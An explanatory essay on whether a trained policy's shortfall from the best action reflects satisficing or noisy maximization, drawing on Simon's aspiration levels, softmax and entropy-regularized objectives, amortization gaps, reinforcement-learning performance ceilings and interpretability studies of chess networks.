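# Whether a trained network's shortfall from the best action is satisficing or noisy maximization

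## What do satisficing, noisy maximization and amortization error mean?

A neural network trained to choose actions usually chooses ones slightly worse than the best available. This gap might work like a standard of "good enough" and stay the same however capable the network becomes, or it might only be error around the best action and shrink as the network grows.

### Policies, values and the argmax

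A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The policies at issue are trained networks that take a description of the situation, pass it through their layers once, and output an action. A robot's policy might take the angles and velocities of the joints and return a torque for each motor.

The value of an action is how good it is by some stated objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, this is usually the total reward expected after taking the action. The action with the highest value is the argmax. Computing an argmax means comparing the options by value and returning the top one. A rule can return the best action without making this comparison, just as a person can take the fastest way home out of habit.

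The shortfall is the value of the best available action minus the average value of the policy's actions. If the best action is worth 10 and the policy's choices average 9, the shortfall is 1. Researchers more often use the term regret, and often add it up over many choices. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) sum the difference between the best option's expected reward and the chosen option's over every trial, so a hundred choices that each fall short by 1 make a regret of 100. They also grade satisficing methods by regret, so that all methods are on one scale. Regret therefore measures how far a policy falls short of the best result, but not whether the policy was aiming for that result.

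### Satisficing

The idea of satisficing grew out of a dispute over playground funding. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) recalled a field study in Milwaukee in the 1930s. The heads of two public agencies agreed on the recreation program's goals but fought over how to split the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal return of one against that of the other. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how the money spent related to the good it did.

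The textbook chooser knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, and ranks them all on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a chooser who needs much less. In one of his examples, someone selling a house receives offers one after another and may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon's chooser does the same with options in general, examining them one at a time and taking the first whose value reaches a set threshold, called the aspiration level, A.

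A seller may never have offers of $16,000 and $25,000 at the same time. This was Simon's first answer to the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000, even if both offers are acceptable. If the $16,000 offer comes on Monday and the $25,000 offer would have come on Thursday, the seller can't choose the higher one on Monday.

Simon thought chess players do something similar, even though moves don't come to them in any fixed order. They look for a move that leads to a clearly won position, and stop when they find one. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. When Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The procedure makes the player's choice somewhat less predictable, because when several moves are good enough, the choice depends on the order in which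 the player considers them, and Simon had no theory of that order.

In Simon's account, the aspiration level also changes, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. A falling level ensures that the search ends, since some option will eventually qualify, while a rising level reduces the acceptable options until few remain. A chooser can also respond to scarcity by widening the search without lowering the standard, and Simon expected more persistent organisms to tend to do this. He called this way of choosing satisficing, and in a second paper, published in 1956, he concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize.

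Using a threshold doesn't necessarily make someone a satisficer, though. In the appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price. On any given day, it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose the seller gets one offer on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and must take whatever comes on the third day. The average offer on the third day is $16,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. On the first day, waiting gives a one-in-three chance of $20,000 and is otherwise worth $16,000, for an average of about $17,333. The optimal seller therefore refuses $16,000 on the first day but is willing to take it on the second.

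From outside, this looks just like a satisficer whose aspirations fall. But to compute the thresholds, the seller needs the probabilities of offers on all the later days, which Simon thought people seldom have. His own seller starts with a high price and adjusts it by feel as offers come in, until one is acceptable. In his Nobel lecture, Simon granted that aspirations which keep adapting might, in long-run equilibrium, lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included. This is awkward for the satisficing reading of trained networks, because if the standard of "good enough" rises whenever better actions come within reach, the shortfall shrinks and the behavior looks more and more like maximization. The satisficing reading is distinct only if the aspiration level stays fixed.

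A rule that picks the highest-scoring option can still be satisficing. Shinriki and colleagues study a learning rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing, for repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. It scores each option by multiplying the share of past trials spent on it by its average payoff minus the aspiration level, then picks the highest score. Suppose option X has had 80 of 100 trials and averaged a payoff of 0.6, while option Y has had 20 and averaged 0.7. With an aspiration level of 0.5, X scores 0.08 and Y scores 0.04, so the rule picks X, which is familiar and good enough, even though Y has the higher average. With a level of 0.8, both scores are negative (−0.16 and −0.02), and the rule switches to the less familiar Y. The last step is an argmax over a score that depends on the aspiration level, not over value.

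### Noisy maximization

The rival picture is of a chooser who aims at the best option and sometimes misses. Its standard formula descends from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published *Individual Choice Behavior* in 1959. Give every option a positive strength. Then, in the summary by Decision Science News, the probability of selecting an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. If the strength of an action grows exponentially with its value V, the rule becomes

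$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(V(a)/T)}{\sum_b \exp(V(b)/T)}$$

where the sum runs over all the available actions. In short, P(a) is proportional to exp(value/T). Machine-learning researchers call this function the softmax. Wikipedia's *Luce's choice axiom* traces it back to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics, which is why T has the name temperature.

The temperature T sets the amount of randomness. An action worth 2 more than another is exp(2/T) times as likely to be chosen, which is about 7.4 times at T = 1 and 1.5 times at T = 5. As T goes to zero, the chooser always takes the best action, and as T grows without limit, all actions become equally likely. At any temperature in between, better actions are chosen more often than worse ones, and no threshold separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

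The formula gives choice probabilities but doesn't specify what produces them. The random-utility tradition, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, offers one possible mechanism. The chooser looks at every option, misjudges each value by a random amount, and takes the option that seems best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale T, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. A temperature of 2.3 corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 3 units of value. This chooser computes an argmax over noisy values, but a device that draws an action from a stored table of probabilities, without comparing options, can produce the same choices.

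The errors in this account vary from one attempt to the next. Someone who overrates the same option every time makes a consistent error, which averaging over more attempts will not remove. "Noisy" most naturally describes random errors, but a trained network may well make both kinds.

### Amortized policies and their error

Direct optimization means searching for a good action in each new situation by evaluating candidates, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves before playing one. With a one-pass policy, the optimization has, in effect, happened in advance.

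Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form. Each context x has a best answer y*(x), which is the y that minimizes an objective f(y; x). Instead of solving for y*(x) every time, one trains a network on many contexts to predict it directly from x. In control problems, x is the state of the system, y is the action, and f is the value with its sign reversed, so y*(x) is the argmax of the value and the policy is a learned prediction of it. The method is called "amortized" because the computation needed for optimizing is spread over many uses. The term came from variational inference, a branch of statistics that fits simple distributions to complicated ones, but Amos says that reinforcement learning researchers also handle control problems almost exclusively this way.

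Amortization can make optimization thousands of times faster. In one of Amos's examples, a model trained on images of handwritten digits, the amortized component handles a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

The network does not check how good its answer is in each individual case. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it maps the context to an answer without access to the objective, and policies are typically of this type. A semi-amortized model does use the objective, for instance to improve a first guess over a few steps. Training can either fit the network's outputs to solutions that have already been computed or minimize the objective directly. Both methods improve an average over many contexts, so a network with a low training loss can still give a poor answer in a particular one.

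People use "amortization error" for the resulting loss in both a loose and a strict sense, and roasting beef illustrates the difference. A common rule of thumb is twenty minutes per pound plus twenty more, which gives a three-pound joint 80 minutes. Somebody worked out the rule by testing many joints, and cooks have reused it since. Suppose a particular three-pound joint would taste best, scoring 10 points, with a hot start and a slow finish. At one steady temperature it can score at most 9, after 70 minutes. The rule's 80 minutes gives it 8.

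Loosely, the amortization error is the full 2 points that the cook loses by following the rule instead of working out how best to cook this joint. The strict term, amortization gap, compares the rule's output with the best output of the same form. The rule gives a single time at a steady temperature, and the best such time scores 9, so the gap is 1 point. The cook loses the other point by using a single time at a steady temperature at all, so even a perfect rule for choosing that time would lose it. The same distinction matters for a network when we ask which parts of its shortfall disappear as it gets larger.

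Amortization error, in either sense, is a source of shortfall. Satisficing and noisy maximization describe how the shortfall behaves, so a network's amortization error could in principle fit either description.

### Four actions, two choosers

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Four actions are available, worth 10, 8, 5 and 0.

A satisficer with A = 7 considers the four actions one at a time in random order and takes the first worth at least 7. It never takes the 5 or the 0. It is equally likely to reach the 10 or the 8 first, so it takes each half the time, for an average value of 9. On average, it looks at fewer than two of the four actions.

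A noisy maximizer with T = 2.3 chooses among the same four actions. Their strengths, exp(value/2.3), are about 77.3, 32.4, 8.8 and 1, which add up to 119.5. Dividing each strength by this total gives the probabilities in the second row below.

| Chooser | Takes the 10 | Takes the 8 | Takes the 5 | Takes the 0 | Average value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, A = 7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
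| Noisy maximizer, T = 2.3 | 65% | 27% | 7% | 1% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The temperature was chosen to make the averages agree, but a temperature that does this always exists. As T rises from zero, the noisy maximizer's average falls continuously from 10 toward 5.75, the mean of the four values. A satisficer with a lower standard, A = 4, takes the 10, the 8 and the 5 equally often and falls short by about 2.3 on average, which a noisy maximizer matches at some higher temperature.

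Even a shortfall of zero would not distinguish satisficing from noisy maximization. Shinriki and colleagues point out that if the aspiration level is halfway between the best option and the second best, only the best option meets it, so satisficing is equivalent to optimizing. Here that level is 9, and a satisficer with that level always takes the 10.

A one-pass network could reproduce either row of the table in its output probabilities. It need not receive the actions one after another or run a search that it could stop, so calling it a satisficer can only mean that it chooses as if some fixed threshold A separated the acceptable actions from the rest. One would measure a shortfall of 1 whether or not such a threshold exists, so detecting it takes other evidence, such as how the choices shift when the values of the actions change.

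## Which parts of a policy's shortfall disappear as the network grows?

If a policy's shortfall is only error, a more capable network should have less of it. But a network can miss the best action for several reasons, and making it larger removes only some of them. A shortfall that persists as networks grow might come from an aspiration level or from another cause that size doesn't affect.

### Splitting the shortfall

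The shortfall divides into two parts:

$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{network}} = (V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{form}}) + (V_{\text{form}} - V_{\text{network}})$$

V<sub>best</sub> is the value of the best available action, V<sub>form</sub> is the value of the best output that has the form the network must use, and V<sub>network</sub> is the average value of what the policy does. Researchers call V<sub>best</sub> − V<sub>form</sub> the approximation gap and V<sub>form</sub> − V<sub>network</sub> the amortization gap. In the roast beef example, each gap was 1 point. V<sub>form</sub> is hard to measure because you have to find the best permitted output for each case separately.

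The approximation gap depends on the form of the output. Suppose a steering policy can turn the wheel only in steps of 10 degrees, and the best angle is 14 degrees. The closest it can get is 10. Engineers can close this gap by allowing finer steps, but not by enlarging the network.

The amortization gap can have several causes. The network may be too small to represent the mapping from situations to good outputs. It may have been trained on too few examples, or on examples unlike the situations it later encounters, as when a driving policy has learned only from drivers who never skidded. Training may also have produced poor weights when the same network could do better with others. A larger network directly fixes only the first of these problems.

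The same gap also includes two losses that aren't failures of learning. The training objective may reward some randomness, and the policy may sample its actions from its output probabilities instead of taking the most probable one.

### Objectives that reward randomness

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often reward a policy for being somewhat random, so that it keeps trying different actions. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The policy then has to maximize

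$$\sum_a p(a)\,V(a) + T\,H(p)$$

where T sets how much a unit of entropy is worth.

At the best set of probabilities, moving a small amount of probability from one action to another can't change the total, because otherwise that move or its reverse would improve it. Adding probability to action a changes the total at the rate V(a) − T ln p(a) − T. This rate must be the same for every action, so V(a) − T ln p(a) equals some constant c. Solving for p(a) gives exp((V(a) − c)/T), which is proportional to exp(V(a)/T). The constant c is set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

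This is the noisy maximizer's formula, but the derivation contains no noise or error. In the four-action example, a perfect network trained with T = 2.3 would choose exactly as the noisy maximizer did. Its actions average 9.0 and its entropy bonus adds 2.0, for a total of 11.0, while a policy that always took the action worth 10 would get 10 and no bonus. The network therefore has no shortfall on its training objective, though it has a shortfall of 1 in value. Lowering T will reduce that shortfall, but more capacity, data or training will not.

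A related penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy p<sub>0</sub>, usually the one it started from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes language models under an objective that subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probability distribution differs from the reference policy's. The same derivation then makes p(a) proportional to p<sub>0</sub>(a) exp(V(a)/β).

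Suppose the reference policy takes the 8 70% of the time and each of the other three actions 10% of the time. With β = 2.3, the best policy under the penalty takes the 8 about 72% of the time and the 10 only 25%, and falls short by about 1.6 on average. It favors the 8 only because the reference policy did, and no threshold is involved, but an observer might well conclude that it has settled for a familiar option that is good enough.

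Always taking the most probable action, instead of sampling from the policy, helps only where the policy already ranks the best action first. With the entropy bonus, the most probable action here is the 10, so the shortfall disappears. With the KL penalty, the most probable action is the 8, so the shortfall rises from 1.6 to 2.

Whether a language model solves a problem can depend heavily on the draw. Cheng and colleagues gave a model with 14 billion parameters a set of puzzles called BoxNet. On average, it solved 3.8% of them in a single attempt, but it solved 34.0% at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the figures were 9.9% and 51.0%. But to benefit from the extra attempts, someone has to check up to 1,024 answers per puzzle, which brings back the search that amortization was supposed to avoid.

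### Measuring the two gaps

In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) named and measured the two gaps. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained on images. The decoder turns a short list of numbers, the code, into an image. The encoder takes an image and estimates which codes could have produced it. Like a policy, the encoder gives in one pass an answer that could also be found by optimizing each case separately.

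The encoder can only output independent bell curves, one for each number in the code. The exact answer usually has a more complicated shape, which creates an approximation gap. The encoder may also fail to output the best-fitting bell curves, which creates an amortization gap.

Cremer and colleagues needed three values for each image. The first was the value of the exact answer, which they estimated with slow sampling methods. The second was the score of the best bell curves, which they found by adjusting the curves for that one image until the score stopped improving. The third was the score of the bell curves that the encoder produced in its single pass. The per-image optimization took so much computation that they used only 1,000 images from each of the two easier datasets and 100 from the hardest.

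The gaps below are in nats, a unit of log probability. Losing 1 nat means the model's guaranteed probability for an image is lower by a factor of about 2.7.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap with larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Simplified color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 | not measured |

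The amortization gap made up about half of the total for digits and 72% for photographs, so its share rose as the images became harder. Increasing the encoder's hidden layers from 200 units to 500 cut the amortization gap by 17% for digits and 27% for clothing, while the approximation gap stayed about the same for digits and rose to 3.65 for clothing. This is what we would expect if capacity affects only the amortization gap. But most of that gap remained, and two encoder sizes are too few to show whether a large enough encoder would eliminate it.

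A larger decoder reduced the approximation gap, from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.63 with four. The decoder defines the problem that the encoder has to solve, and Cremer and colleagues concluded that a flexible decoder learns to make the exact answers closer to bell curves. This doesn't happen with a robot's policy, because training can't change the physics of the robot's joints to fit the form of the policy's output.

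The two gaps are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues fixed the decoder and retrained very simple encoders with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats when the encoders' answers were limited to bell curves, and 13.10 when a more flexible form was allowed. The flexible form added many parameters of its own, which partly made up for the encoder's simplicity. Someone who enriches the form of a policy's output may likewise add capacity without meaning to.

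### When a larger network does worse

All these gaps come from training images, but a policy has to act in situations it hasn't seen before. Cremer and colleagues also tracked the gaps on held-out clothing images during training, and found that the larger encoder overfitted the training images and gave poor answers for new ones.

In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) used this to argue for limiting the encoder. On new images of digits, their standard model had a total gap (approximation plus amortization) of 8.54 nats, and a larger encoder raised it to 11.32. The decoder also got worse, since the model as a whole fitted the new images about 0.5 nats worse.

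They then made the encoder less flexible. In one version, they added random noise to its input during training, which forces it to produce similar outputs for similar images. The gap fell to 6.34 nats, and the model fitted new digits about 0.5 nats better than the standard one. Capping the size of the encoder's weights worked about as well. Too much noise made the encoder too crude and worsened the results. On a third dataset, of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the restricted models still fitted new images better, but their gap did not shrink.

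The results from Shu and colleagues show that one can't judge the effect of capacity without knowing how much data the network had. They don't show that small encoders are better in general, because the researchers deliberately chose small datasets, on which overfitting is likely. If a larger policy trained on the same data has a larger shortfall, it may have overfit. A fixed aspiration level would be a strange cause for that increase, but the increase also contradicts the simple version of noisy maximization, in which error shrinks whenever the network grows.

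### Gaps that no network closes

Some amortization gaps remain even with unlimited capacity, plentiful data and perfect training. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, asked when a network's answers can equal those found by optimizing each case separately. Their argument starts from the fact that a function always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose two days have the same temperature reading but different best answers, because one follows a heat wave and the other a frost. A network that receives only the day's reading must give the same answer for both, which is wrong for at least one of them.

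On an artificial series in which each hidden quantity depends on the previous observation, a network given only the current observation fell short even with 20 units in each hidden layer. When the network also received the previous observation, 4 units per layer were enough to eliminate the shortfall.

Even this remedy fails for some hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends on the one before it. Every observation bears on every hidden state, and by a different amount each time. Margossian and Blei proved that no function of only part of the data can give the best answer for every hidden state. Adding layers doesn't help, because the function still lacks the missing information. If the function sees all the data, the gap closes trivially.

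When the input contains what the network needs, quite small networks can be enough. For one simple model, Margossian and Blei closed the gap for 10,000 observations by learning just three numbers. For a harder model, a network with 4 units per layer could close it, but some runs still hadn't converged after 20,000 steps, apparently because of their random starting weights. Wider networks typically converged faster, but width didn't guarantee success. The failed runs fell short because of imperfect training, which someone who saw only one of them might easily mistake for a lack of capacity.

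Whether missing information counts as shortfall depends on what the policy is compared with. A driver who can't see around a corner may do as well as anyone could with that view but worse than someone with a map of the traffic. The definition of "best available action" therefore has to specify what information the policy may use.

Margossian and Blei also suggest a rough check on a trained network, which is to optimize its answer for a particular case a little further. If the answer improves, the network has probably left a gap. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, found such gaps in policies for simulated control tasks.

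### Chess without search

Chess is convenient for studying these effects in policies because a strong engine can estimate the value of each move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of the engine Stockfish, using positions from 10 million games. The network plays without looking ahead, yet it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It was still weaker than Stockfish. Larger networks generally played better, though they overfitted when trained on few games.

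Some of the network's weakness came from its input rather than its size. The input described the current board but not the game's earlier positions. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, and the current board doesn't show whether a position has occurred before. No network with this input, however large, could tell a winning move from one that allows a draw by repetition, so the researchers handled this with a separate check.

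A network's capacity depends on its design as well as its number of parameters. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched the strength of earlier networks of this kind with about a thirtieth of the computation by giving the network a better way to represent the board. A better design may therefore recover part of a network's shortfall without making the network larger.

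### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning on language models, where performance often seems to level off before it is perfect. These models make one pass through the network for each word or word fragment, and an answer may take thousands of passes, so they aren't strictly one-pass policies. But the network picks each fragment without searching among possible continuations, and a program can check whether the final answer is right.

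Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such training (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt 1,000 problems held out of training, 16 times each, and recorded the share of correct answers, the pass rate. They described its rise with an S-shaped curve:

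$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the amount of computation used for training, R<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. The pass rate is halfway from R<sub>0</sub> to A when C reaches C<sub>mid</sub>, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and found A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. The curve then closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. With this B, the model has made about 76% of its eventual gain at twice C<sub>mid</sub> and 98% at ten times C<sub>mid</sub>. Training beyond that adds almost nothing, although more than a third of attempts still fail.

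Performance that climbs, slows and then settles well short of perfect looks like what a satisficer would do. For this run the plateau seems real, at least over the range Khatri and colleagues tested. The S-shaped curve they fitted has a built-in ceiling, A, and they only considered values of A between 0.45 and 0.80. When they fitted a power law to the same run, the ceiling came out at 1.0, or at 0.74 if they left out more of the early training. They rejected the power law because the actual pass rate flattened near 0.65, as the S-shaped curve had predicted.

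Cheng and colleagues show that a ceiling can be hard to see in advance. They trained the same model twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once with about 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line to the first 200 training steps of each run. The line, plotted against the logarithm of computation, has no ceiling. Over those steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers continued training to step 350, almost doubling the computation, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off.

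Performance in the mathematics run may level off further on. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of the training, that both curves approximate the same underlying process over a limited range. A good fit over such a range is therefore weak evidence of where, or whether, performance will stop rising.

### What sets the ceiling?

In Khatri and colleagues' curves, training continues while the network's size stays fixed. They also trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the training computation. So the smaller model's remaining shortfall at its ceiling was partly due to its limited capacity. Allowing answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. Longer answers give the model more computation for each problem, which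 a policy that answers in a single pass doesn't have.

Other changes raised the ceiling without enlarging the network. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the network calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which disturbs training. When Khatri and colleagues had both programs use more precise numbers for the network's final calculation, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the loss function (the formula that turns rewards into changes to the network) and training on more problems at a time also raised it substantially. Imperfect training is a simpler explanation for the lower ceiling than an aspiration level of 0.52, because it would be odd for more precise arithmetic to raise the model's standards.

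Researchers disagree about which training choices affect the ceiling on performance. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says that numerical precision and the design of the loss mainly affect how fast training approaches the ceiling, while the data, the quality of the answer checker and the network's architecture can move the ceiling itself. Khatri and colleagues' results partly fit both views. Higher precision made a large difference in their early recipe, but when they removed it from their finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error of about 0.02. Low precision may do much less harm once the rest of the recipe is stable.

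What the network learned before reinforcement learning also matters. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted ceilings for ten runs of models that all had 20 million parameters. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Models that had reached a lower prediction error in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, had higher ceilings, and a straight-line fit to that error accounted for 90% of the variation. Estimating ceilings for larger models would have required about ten times as much reinforcement learning per run, so these runs don't show whether the same relationship holds for them.

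*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also treats the end result of reinforcement learning as dependent on the starting point. Its curve has a separate ceiling for each amount of prior training on worked examples.

The training signal can also cause a plateau. Khatri and colleagues use a common scheme in which the model attempts each problem 16 times, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for those 16. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to that update. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has about a 15% chance of producing at least one success in 16. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is below 2%. The network therefore seldom learns from the hardest problems, which would slow its progress long before it could solve all of them.

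*Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers a more general explanation for a widely used algorithm of this type. It treats the plateau as a fixed point of the training process, where training no longer raises or lowers performance on average. This state can be stable even if no option has passed a test of being good enough. Changing the process can move the fixed point, as the ceiling moved with more precise numbers.

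The KL penalty can't have caused the plateaus that Khatri and colleagues found, because they left it out of their training objective. Random draws may explain some of the remaining shortfall, since the pass rate averages over sampled answers. How much of it would vanish with repeated attempts depends partly on how much of the error is random and how much is consistent, and the two can respond differently to network size.

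The recipe of Khatri and colleagues has one real "good enough" rule. Once the model has solved a training problem in at least 90% of its attempts, the training program drops that problem for good. The rule is part of the program, not the policy, and it raised the fitted ceiling, presumably because more of the training then went to problems the model hadn't mastered. Even if the model never improved on the dropped problems, it would fail each of them at most one time in ten. If the held-out problems behave similarly, the rule could explain at most about 0.1 of the 0.355 gap between the pass rate and a perfect score. The rest comes from problems the model doesn't yet solve 90% of the time.

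## Does a trained policy ever compute an argmax?

Taken literally, a noisy maximizer compares its options and picks the one that looks best. Some writers on AI safety deny that trained networks do this. If they are right, "error around a maximum" may be a misleading description of the shortfall, because the network was not searching for a maximum.

### The claim

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, argued that AI safety researchers often picture AI systems as direct optimizers, though existing systems are mostly amortized. A direct optimizer uses the objective when it chooses an action, whereas an amortized one uses it only in training. In reinforcement learning, rewards adjust the network's weights during training, and the trained network then repeats and generalizes the behavior that earned reward.

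Millidge argues that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would only model its training data perfectly. A perfect language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 would return what people today write when they speculate about the future, because its training data contain no such book.

DragonGod (2023), in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, restated the claim in terms of the argmax. A direct optimizer computes an argmax, or something close to it, each time it acts. An amortized optimizer evaluates a fixed function it learned earlier, and does not directly compute an argmax for any particular objective. DragonGod placed these at two ends of a spectrum, with people somewhere in between.

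Skillful behavior alone doesn't show that a trained network is searching. One commenter on Millidge's essay argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that something close to search must be happening inside them. Another replied that large-scale training could have produced heuristics that yield the same behavior without any search.

A fixed function can compute an argmax. For example, a program that examines every line of play three moves deep and returns the best move is a fixed function from boards to moves. Whether a trained policy computes an argmax depends on which computation it carries out, and training could in principle produce a search. A commenter on DragonGod's post illustrated this with a deliberately silly learner that tries a direct optimizer and a random procedure and keeps whichever does better on the data.

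Millidge himself made a similar reservation, writing that for some problems the best way for a network to get the right answer may be to contain a direct optimizer, which AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer. He doubted that the networks of the time could contain powerful ones, because search usually needs repetition and branching, and a single pass has a fixed number of steps. He was uncertain about this and thought larger networks or new designs might change it. One commenter objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires.

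### What the claim could deny

"Computing an argmax" could mean picking the most probable output, comparing the values of actions, or searching over future outcomes. A system can do any one of these without the others.

Picking the most probable output does not always maximize value, though it is the selection method most easily mistaken for maximization. In the four-action example, the most probable action under the KL penalty had a value of 8, while another action had a value of 10.

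Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares actions by value without searching. The network estimates the value of each action, and the program around it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Millidge counts Q-learning as amortized because rewards shape the estimates only during training. His category therefore includes systems that compare options at every step using learned value estimates.

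A system can also search without comparing values, as Simon's chess player does by stopping at the first clearly won position.

A commenter in DragonGod's thread wrote that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, "is also doing an argmax" at temperature 0, so it was unclear what fundamentally separates it from a direct optimizer. At temperature 0, the program does always take the most probable next word. But that word could well be wrong if the texts the model learned from named Sydney as Australia's capital more often than Canberra. The reply also doesn't address whether the network compared values or looked ahead to arrive at its probabilities.

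A quantilizer ranks a set of ordinary actions by value and picks at random from the better part, such as the best ten of a hundred. Its choices are better than a typical action, but it avoids the extreme actions that a maximizer might find. Another commenter in the thread asked where amortized optimization lies between a quantilizer and an optimizer, and suspected that it was closer to the quantilizer. The reply was that amortization is a separate dimension, so the question was like asking where the z axis lies between the x and y axes.

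This answer seems right about amortization in general. "Quantilizer" and "optimizer" describe which actions an agent takes, while "amortized" describes how it arrives at them. A network trained to imitate a quantilizer and one trained to imitate an optimizer would both be amortized. The commenter's question still makes sense for any particular network, though, because one can measure how often it takes the best action and how often a merely good one.

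### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it searches or compares values. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through possible moves, but the researchers used only the network, which takes in a board and returns a probability for every legal move after one pass through 15 layers. The network has a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares matter to its choice.

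"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of move even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

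To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each board slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced one square's activations with those from the altered board. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the correct move's odds enough, on average, to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most sensitive other square had less than a third of that effect.

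They also found a connection that carries information from the second move's landing square back to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this one number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, to zero reduced the correct move's odds by at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. They also trained a probe, a small model that extracts information from a network's activations. It predicted where the player's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

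This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the same network processes several sequences of moves, in some positions up to seven moves ahead. A network could still represent several sequences and choose among them on some basis other than their value.

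### Winning moves that the network drops

In some positions, this network's final choice of move seems to contradict its own estimates of value. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, as though the network had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which at least one earlier layer gave the winning move the highest probability but the final output did not. In almost half of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

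The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given board. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the board after the winning move and to the board after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the estimate was higher after the winning move, so the final layers either didn't compare the two moves by these estimates or did so incorrectly.

The figure covers only puzzles that the network got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the network chooses against its own estimates in ordinary play. The comparison also required running the network again on each resulting board, so it can't be made in a single pass.

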